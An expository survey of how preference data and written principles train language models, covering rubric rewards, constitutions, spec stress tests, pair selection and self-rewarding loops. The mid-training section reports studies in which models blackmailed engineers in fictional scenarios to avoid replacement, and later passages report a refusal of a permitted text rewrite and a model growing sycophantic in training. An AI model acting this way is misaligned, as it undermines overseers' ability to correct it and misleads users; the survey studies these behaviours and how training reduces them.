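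Lambert also reproduces a prompt for writing rubrics for science questions. The model receives the question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Those for essential facts, important reasoning and optional extras carry weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. A judge then decides which criteria apply to an answer, and the score is

S = (sum of the weights that apply) / (sum of all positive weights).

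Suppose the question is why ice floats on water. A shortened rubric might have four criteria, which a judge applies to three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains that freezing molecules form an open lattice | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Gives an example, such as lakes freezing from the top | 1 | no | yes | yes |
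| Attributes floating to trapped air | −2 | no | yes | no |
| Score | | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Answer A scores (5 + 4)/10 = 0.9 and would be the chosen answer in pairs with B and C. In reinforcement learning, the developer can use the scores directly as rewards.

Answer C beats B even though C never mentions density. Under the rubric-writing prompt, leaving out an essential point invalidates an answer, but a weighted sum only deducts points for it. A developer who means the rule literally has to add it to the formula, for instance by scoring any answer that misses an essential point as zero. A single wrong verdict can also change the ranking. If the judge mistakenly decides that C mentions density, C's score rises to 1.0 and it overtakes A.

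OpenAI learned its weights from ranked answers, but here the model that writes the rubric also picks the weights, so their quality depends on how well that model weighs the criteria. The reference answer helps only if it is right. Scoring eight answers separately on each of ten criteria takes 80 calls to the judge, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair of answers in both orders. A judge can instead read the whole rubric and give each answer one score. This takes fewer calls but makes the judge's errors harder to trace.

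*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the approach to medical and scientific questions, and its best version outperformed training on a judge's overall score. Lambert considers the gains well established for scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Developers have since applied rubrics to long-form writing and to research reports that a model compiles from many sources. To reduce the work of writing a rubric for every prompt, they often start from a general one for the subject.

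### Anthropic's constitution of January 2026

While rubrics divide a judgment into small parts, Anthropic has moved towards a single long document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaces a list of separate principles with an explanation of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and why it wants them. The document has more than 35,000 tokens, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Part of the constitution's content was public before its release, because a user had got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used that text in training.

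Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic explained when it released the document that Claude uses it to create several kinds of training data, including data that helps a model learn the constitution. Claude also writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers. The rankings are the nearest equivalent of the AI labels from 2022.

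Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, gives a similar account, though he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He says a developer can put a constitution in a model's instructions, but he considers its use in creating and grading training data more important. He also notes that Anthropic's published constitution covers only its main production models, and not necessarily models used for research or other special purposes.

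Anthropic hasn't published the prompts Claude uses to rank answers, the number of rankings, how often they agree with human rankings, or how it combines them with human labels. It is also unclear whether Claude reads the whole constitution for each ranking or only the relevant passages. The two approaches would require very different amounts of computation. Reading 35,000 tokens for each of the roughly 183,000 comparisons in the 2022 experiment would take about 6.4 billion tokens, before counting the prompts and answers.

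For these reasons, outsiders can read the standard but can't reproduce the labels or measure their accuracy, which they could partly do with the 2022 method. OpenAI also discloses only part of its process. It says its Model Spec describes intended behaviour, is written mainly for people, and isn't a complete description of how the company trains its models. Many examples in the Spec give a prompt with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, the same format as a preference pair, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it trains on them.

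### Teaching the principles before post-training

Labels and demonstrations show a model what to do in particular cases, but several rules may fit the same cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

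Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. It uses the same next-word prediction as pretraining, on synthetic documents about the model's intended values. These documents contain no preference pairs, but they change what the model learns from later examples.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. Models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In similar tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can do harm to prevent this. The table gives the average share of cases in which the model did harm.

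| | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Mid-training, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were ordinary short conversations, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. Neither mid-training nor demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. However, the comparison used only the demonstrations from deliberative alignment, not its reinforcement learning. With up to 80,000 demonstrations, Qwen3 also reached nearly zero without mid-training, as long as the demonstrations included reasoning. Mid-training may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, although the test was too easy by then to reveal any remaining difference.

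The researchers also tested different versions of the document. All had the same five rules, but one added explanations of the values behind them and another added more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explanations lowered it to 2%. For Qwen3, the figures in the same order were 6%, 2% and 0%.

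Researchers at Oxford and Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, tested mid-training with material based on Anthropic's constitution. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (2026) describes the study, led by the doctoral student Desiree Cho. The team compared models trained on this material with a control model straight after mid-training, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on unrelated tasks. The last comparison matters because even later training on harmless content can undo safety training.

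The models trained on the constitutional material did better on several safety tests, including questions unlike those in their training, and were less likely to blackmail. They lost little general ability. Some of the gains shrank in conversations that pressured the model or set two values against each other. Including constitutional material mattered more than how the researchers organised it. A developer could therefore try the method without first finding the best format, but would still need post-training to teach the model how to act when its principles conflict.

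## How much a written principle decides

A constitution can include one principle that favors honest answers and another that favors kind ones. To label a pair of answers, a judge must decide whether each principle applies, which answer follows it better, and which principle takes priority when they conflict. A bare list of principles doesn't settle these questions, so two judges can follow the same list and produce different labels.

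### One pair, two defensible verdicts

Suppose a user has written a poem for their father's funeral, which starts in an hour, and asks whether it is good. Answer A points out that the rhymes in the second verse are forced and the last line is a cliché. Answer B tells the user that the poem shows how much they loved their father, and doesn't mention the faults.

One judge might prefer A because the user asked a direct question and B leaves the impression that the poem is good. Another might prefer B because everything in it is true and the user has no time to rewrite the poem.

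The judges may disagree about whether leaving out a fault is dishonest. If it isn't, both answers are honest and the kinder one is better. They may also disagree about how much weight to give honesty relative to kindness. A rule that honesty comes first would settle the second disagreement but not the first. A third answer might be both honest and kind, but a judge can only choose between the two it is given.

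Anthropic's 2022 method drew one principle at random for each comparison, so conflicts between principles appear across the dataset rather than within a single comparison. Suppose the feedback model prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.9 under the honesty principle and 0.1 under the kindness principle. If similar pairs get each principle equally often, the average label is 0.5, and the reward model learns to score such answers equally, even though nobody decided that the two principles should cancel out.

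In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares such cases to lawsuits that existing rules and precedents don't settle. A court has to weigh the competing interests, but unlike a preference pair, its ruling includes reasons that guide later decisions.

### Working backwards from labels to principles

Inverse constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, reverses the constitutional AI process of turning principles into labels. A language model takes pairs that people have labelled and proposes principles that would explain their choices. A model then tries to reproduce those choices using the principles, without access to the labels.

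*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) splits this process into three jobs. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle separately to each pair and votes for one answer or marks the principle as not applicable. An executor combines the principles into a label. The executor is usually a model judge that reads all the principles and picks an answer, so nobody can see how it weighed them. The researchers compared this kind of judge with four explicit ways of combining the votes.

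The researchers used three datasets: PRISM, AlpacaEval, which covers instruction-following, and Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public. Each had 520 or 800 training pairs for finding principles and 128 or 400 pairs for testing them. The researchers combined each dataset with each of six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1), which made 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs.

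Many of the principles were too narrow to be useful. One was to choose the response with more specific hashtags. In the list that DeepSeek produced for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs. At least half of the principles were right every time they applied in training, but their average accuracy on the test pairs was 59%.

The researchers therefore added a refinement step that discarded weak principles early and had the model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they had failed. The rewritten principles often included exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the prompt calls for brevity. The table gives average results on the test pairs before and after refinement.

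| Way of reaching a label | Human labels recovered, before | Human labels recovered, after | Agreement with the model judge, before | Agreement with the model judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority of the votes | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees together | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
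| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Before refinement, the judge and the majority vote used the same principles but gave different labels to 27% of the pairs. Two methods with these accuracies would disagree on 47% if their errors were independent. The principles therefore seem to partly constrain the label, although some of the agreement may come from using the same model for the votes and the judge.

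Refinement made the judge and the majority vote almost equally accurate. The judge's earlier advantage probably came from using its own preferences where the list was inadequate. That makes the labels more accurate, but the list explains them less well.

The single decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree checks one principle at a time. To reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly, where d is odd, it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A few hundred training pairs can't support a tree that large, so a practical tree uses only a handful of the principles.

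Models also disagreed about what a single principle meant. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer 72% of the time before refinement and 73% after it. A model that repeated the task agreed with its own earlier votes 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models comes from each model's own inconsistency. Using a different model adds about eight percentage points of disagreement. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, also lowers the average. Before refinement, it agreed with the others on 66% of votes, while the other five agreed with one another on 75%. Stronger models might agree more often, but Clifford and colleagues didn't test the largest ones.

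A list of principles may predict the labels without being the reason for them. On PRISM, lists from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini each recovered about 66% of the test labels. DeepSeek's list emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while GPT-4o mini's emphasised inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice.

Recovering two thirds of the labels is a modest result, since guessing would recover half. But labellers disagree with each other, so no list of principles could recover every label. A developer writing a constitution also has an easier task, because it has no earlier choices to reproduce. The disagreements between executors and between models matter more for training, since they would affect new labels too.

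### Stress tests of model specifications

Companies' specifications are much longer than 30 principles, and they include examples and orders of priority. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how models behave when values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Models then wrote requests where no answer could satisfy both values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

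Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests, and a model scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Differences between companies' models are unsurprising, because each company wants different behaviour. Agreement among one company's models is a better test of a specification, so the researchers also compared five OpenAI models.

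Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked the five models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. By majority verdict, they found problems with all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Some of these scenarios exposed conflicts within the spec. For example, when a request for risky information might come from a genuine researcher, answering could breach the safety rules, while refusing could breach the rule to assume good intentions.

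The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, two judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time on whether an answer had a problem. They flagged about 40% of answers on average, so chance alone would produce 52% agreement.

One user asked a model to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini accepted the refusal because the Spec allows a model to push back when a request conflicts with the user's interests. Claude rejected it because the Spec allows users to transform their own text. Both judges cited a relevant passage, but they disagreed about which one should take priority.

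Models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about a specification. Models may disagree because of how developers trained them, and if they all resolve a contradiction the same way, comparing their responses won't reveal it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues therefore examined the text itself in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority, because the Spec already settles conflicts between levels of authority. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for contradictions. For each contradiction it reported, it had to describe a concrete situation and explain why the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict.

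When the model had to justify each report, it listed 13 candidate conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. Without that requirement, the same model listed 221, of which only three were real. The specification's exceptions, examples or order of authority resolved most of the others. A long specification can therefore settle many conflicts that a bare list would leave open.

In one confirmed case, a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", so that a program can process it. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

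In a case similar to the funeral poem, a user describes putting their child at risk, then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. A model can follow both by withholding the reassurance, because the first rule doesn't require it. Whether the rules contradict each other therefore depends on how they are interpreted.

The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so five contradictions is a small number, even if the search missed some. Vague wording and unstated trade-offs probably cause more inconsistent labels than outright contradictions do.

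### Who chooses the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles for a model. They recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals on Polis, an online platform for group deliberation. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant or hateful statements, leaving 275.

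Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement with support from 95% of one group and 60% of the other scores 0.57, while one with 86% support in both scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers.

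The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and on grade-school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and only a small one in harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. It also answered some factual questions that the other model avoided, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

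These results show that public input can shape a constitution without measurably reducing the model's ability. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles. The developers also kept considerable control. For example, they excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because they thought a constitution couldn't give the model that ability.

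Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model. Their selection rule may make these trade-offs harder to settle, because it favours principles that almost everyone accepts. Most people would accept both honesty and kindness, but that agreement doesn't help the model choose between them when it writes the funeral poem.

### Human discretion and revisable rules

Defenders of written principles can reply that human labellers also interpret their instructions differently. The three judges of the Model Spec agreed about as often as labellers in early human-feedback projects, who agreed roughly 73% of the time, although the tasks were very different.

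In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared existing human labels with 21 principles. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair better followed each principle, or whether the principle favoured neither. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in the overall preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

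Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but the labellers hadn't received these principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles. The result is good evidence that human labels depend on unwritten criteria, but weaker evidence that people would ignore a constitution if they had one.

Developers can also inspect written principles and revise them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases.

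The researchers then used a model to rewrite five ambiguous rules. They measured disagreement on a scale where 0 means all verdicts are the same and 1 means an even split. Replacing "minimize overall threats to humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered disagreement from 0.413 to 0.033. However, all the verdicts came from one model applying 12 styles of legal interpretation, so the rewritten rules might not bring different models into agreement.

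Greater agreement can also come from a change in meaning. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly complies with the revised rule but arguably not with the original. He and colleagues had seven people check the revisions, and most found no substantial shift in meaning. However, consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule still expresses what its writers wanted.

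Developers can also write more detailed principles. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate constitution for each category of harmful content. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long, and each rule settles a borderline case that would otherwise depend on the labeller. This is practical for a narrow category, but a general assistant would need the same detail for a vast range of requests.

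The evidence supports the claim that written principles are easier to examine and change than the private criteria of human labellers. Carlsmith adds that a published constitution helps outsiders distinguish intended behaviour from mistakes. But outsiders can't reconstruct a label from the text alone, and this is true of Anthropic's 2026 constitution. Recording a separate vote for each principle and taking the majority would make each label easier to trace. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments with refined principles, this method matched human labels only about one percentage point less often than the model judge did.

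## From verdicts to training data, over one round or many

A developer who has a verdict on each of several answers still has to decide which answers to pair. That choice affects what the policy learns, as does repeating the process with the trained policy.

### Eight answers and three sets of pairs

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the problem whose answer is 408. A reward model scores each solution, and a script checks the final answer.

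| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Ends in 408 | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Length in words | 310 | 340 | 180 | 260 | 220 | 90 | 120 | 60 |

Pairing the best score with the worst gives one pair, A over H, and leaves six solutions unused. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, instead keep every pair with a large enough difference in score. For scores r₁ and r₂, they require

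σ( (r₁ − r₂) / τ ) > η,

where τ sets the scale and η is the threshold. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the scores must differ by more than 1.73, and ten pairs qualify. Raising η to 0.90 leaves five. Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones gives fifteen pairs and ignores the scores.

A correct solution beats an incorrect one in only four of the ten pairs. Four others contain two wrong solutions, one contains two right ones, and in the last, the wrong solution B beats the correct solution F. Training on the ten pairs teaches the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, which may include clear explanation as well as correctness. The fifteen pairs teach correctness alone, so the terse solution F beats the well-presented but wrong B.

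The chosen solution is also the longer one in all ten pairs, so a policy could satisfy every label just by writing longer solutions. In the fifteen pairs, the chosen solution is longer only seven times, so length doesn't predict which solution was chosen. A developer can compare lengths this way across a whole dataset before training.

Khaki and colleagues tested their gap rule on Llama 2 7B, with 16 answers and so 120 possible pairs per prompt. The rule beat pairing the best answer with the worst, which beat pairing the best with a random other answer. A random answer may be nearly as good as the best, which makes the label noisy. Lowering η from 0.90 to 0.85 improved results, but lowering it to 0.80 made them slightly worse in two cases. The rule also produced more pairs than the alternatives, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data.

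### Contrast, shared openings and difficulty

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (2024), Kim, Goyal and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington studied pair selection without a reward model. They generated 48,000 prompts that each combine four, five or six of 23 constraints. For example, one constraint limits the length of every word, and another requires each sentence to have more words than the one before. Code checks whether an answer meets each constraint, and the answer's score is the share of constraints it meets.

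They sampled 64 answers per prompt, built datasets of equal size with different gaps between the chosen and rejected answers, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each with DPO. The table shows how often the trained models followed every instruction in an IFEval prompt. Before DPO, the model did so 71.7% of the time.

| | Rejected answer meets three fewer constraints | Two fewer | One fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
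| Chosen answer meets 3 of 4 | 79.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| Chosen answer meets 4 of 4 | 79.2% | 77.4% | 74.1% |

The size of the gap mattered more than whether the chosen answer was perfect. Mixing wide and narrow gaps sometimes improved the result further.

Kim and colleagues also built pairs of answers that begin with the same text, using a tree search that writes part of an answer, tries several continuations and scores the results. The shared opening has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the DPO loss, and training acts only on the part where the answers differ. In a separate set of runs with a gap of one constraint, shared openings raised the IFEval score from 76.7% to 79.6%. With a gap of three, they made little difference and sometimes lowered the score slightly. The search takes more compute than independent sampling, so it is mainly worth considering when a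 developer can't find pairs with a clear gap.

Training on easier prompts gave better results. With the gap held at three constraints, training on four-constraint prompts gave 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 77.8% for six-constraint prompts. The easier training prompts gave better results even on test prompts with six constraints, 14.3% to 12.3%. Sampling more answers per prompt stopped helping at about 32.

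### Pairs of weak answers

If the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is, two poor answers might still make a useful pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this first with a trivial feature, the number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with a heading on nearly every word. DPO thus pushed the model in the direction of the difference, far beyond the number of headings in either answer.

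Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had taken answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. The researchers instead took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as the policy was before this training, and every rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on the same pairs with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9.

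Geng and colleagues proved a version of this result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each update follows the difference between the two teachers, moving the student towards the stronger one and away from the weaker one. That difference points towards the truth whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other, even if both are inaccurate. The teachers' remaining errors add noise, but with many parameters these errors seldom line up with the student's own.

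The method doesn't always work. Pairing Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B or 14B version made the policy worse. Both answers were probably far better than anything the policy could write, and DPO lowered the probability of both. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from two sizes of a search model lowered a stronger student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The same paper checked size-based labels against known answers. Only 18% to 24% of pairs could be ranked using the known answers, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs that could be ranked, the size-based labels were right 84% to 89% of the time for agent tasks but only about 66% for reasoning.

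Even when an answer-key label is correct, the policy may learn mostly from something else. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 mathematics problems and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each. Correct-over-incorrect pairs raised its accuracy most, from about 71.1% to 73.0%. But the other three combinations also helped, including incorrect over correct, and the worst reached 71.9%. These differences are small, and they suggest that, for a model already good at mathematics, much of the benefit comes from something other than the final answer. In a further experiment, the researchers had a judge rate how well each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating differences did as well as training on all 16,500.

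### Unintended lessons

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any difference in their habits becomes part of the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share p of the chosen answers and a share q of the rejected ones. If the two answers are independent, someone who sees only this feature can guess the label correctly with probability

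1/2 + |p − q|/2.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, that is 80%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that figure. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more lists in mathematics and fewer in programming, the differences may cancel out, yet a policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, and Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer one than Gemma 2 9B in 87%. In a dataset with many generators and a judge, the chosen answer was longer only 55% of the time. The answers in pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such length gap but differed in formatting. On grade-school mathematics, a simple classifier that used only formatting ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

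Curci and colleagues then trained a small OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different answers. The original dataset raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. To see how much of this gap came from variety, they drew answers from nine models without using a judge. Three of the four policies they tested did better than with single-pair training, but all did much worse than with the judged data, so variety accounts for only part of the difference. These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success using a single pair, though the two studies trained different policies on different prompts.

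A model can learn a habit from preference data even when no individual pair shows it, as when Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during its DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32%, although an audit found no examples of this behaviour in the training pairs. In half of the dataset, the model that wrote the chosen answers gives in about 22 times as often as the model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the data. Developers would do better to test the generating models for unwanted habits before using them than to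 filter the pairs afterwards.

### Weighting labels by confidence

A judge's confidence offers another way to select pairs. In March 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept every pair but multiplied its loss by

C = 2p − 1,

where p is the judge's probability for the answer it prefers. A pair with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with p = 0.55 gets 0.1. A coin toss gets no weight at all.

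The judges had only 125 million or 500 million parameters. The researchers trained them on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and used them to label the rest, where they matched the human labels only about 65% of the time. Even so, a policy trained on the weighted labels usually scored higher than one trained on the full set of human labels, averaging 68.8% against 66.4% at 1.3 billion parameters and 70.6% against 65.1% at 7 billion. Weighting also beat keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs, a method that discards data and requires a different cut-off for each dataset.

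Those percentages measure how often a reward model prefers a policy's answer to the one it gave before preference training, so they don't directly compare the two final policies. The policies also had different starting points, because the researchers had first trained each one to imitate its own set of chosen answers. Each result comes from a single run. The finding that weighting improves a weak judge's labels is better supported than the claim that such labels beat human ones, and the judge still depended on tens of thousands of human labels.

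### On-policy answers and live rewards

When a preference pair comes from other models, the policy may never write anything like either answer, so learning to choose between them may not change its behaviour much. On-policy data avoid this problem because the policy writes both answers. In experiments by Khaki and colleagues, pairs of the policy's own best and worst answers gave better results than the same number of originally annotated pairs, even when the reward model had learned only from those annotations.

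On-policy data go out of date after enough updates, because the stored answers came from an earlier version of the model. The developer can generate and judge new answers, but this takes a lot of compute. Song describes a method that takes less, which gives more weight to stored pairs whose answers the current policy would be likely to write.

The alternative is to store nothing and turn each verdict into an update at once. GRPO, the method in the RobustTests experiments, does this by giving each answer an advantage. For answer i, it is

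Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group),

and the standard version then divides by the spread of the rewards. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table works this out for four answers, first with an answer key and then with a judge whose reward is the logarithm of its probability that the answer is right. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use this second kind of reward.

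| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer key | yes | no | no | no |
| Reward from the key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Advantage divided by the spread | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Judge's probability of "right" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward from the judge | −0.11 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| Advantage | +0.80 | +0.39 | +0.21 | −1.40 |

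The judge ranks the correct answer first, but two wrong answers also get a positive advantage because the fourth scores so much lower. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, just as a prompt with only right or only wrong answers gives no preference pair. Rentschler and Roberts do not divide by the spread because doing so gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

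Recent technical reports mostly combine stored pairs with live rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO on stored pairs, then reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify, with GRPO used in the reinforcement learning stage for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Olmo 3* uses the same order and reports that imitating a stronger model's answers no longer improved the policy, but pairing those answers with worse ones did. The 2026 reports on coding agents, such as *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, rely more on demonstrations and live test results.

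DeepSeek went further with R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 that had no DPO stage. It used rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. For general requests, it used reward models trained on preference pairs, so it still relied on pairs indirectly. Rewards computed during training have advanced furthest on tasks where a program can judge the output. For other tasks, stored pairs remain attractive because DPO takes less compute and lets developers inspect the data before training.

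### Repeating the loop

A developer can use the trained policy to generate the next round of answers, as Meta did six times for Llama 3. In repeated DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the frozen copy for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that any bias the policy has learned from noisy labels then becomes part of the next round's starting point.

The formula behind DPO shows how this adds up. If each round reaches its ideal policy and the reward r stays the same, the policy after T rounds is proportional to

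π₀(y|x) · exp( T·r(x, y)/β ).

Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.033. The penalty has the same strength in every round, but it only limits the distance from the previous policy, so an error in the reward counts three times. Repeated rounds can lead to overoptimization unless the verdicts improve between them.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Meta researchers tried to improve a language model by using it as its own judge. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, and DPO training on these pairs produced the model that wrote and judged answers in the next round. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The answers also more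 than doubled in length, so part of the gain may reflect the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers.

In July 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added a step that also trained the model's judging. The model compared pairs of its own verdicts, and the better verdict became the chosen response in a second set of preference pairs. The researchers also controlled for length when selecting answers. Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a length-corrected version of the same test.

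### Saturation and loss of diversity

Having a model judge its own answers adds no new information about the world, though the model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it writes one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With β = 1, the ideal update squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

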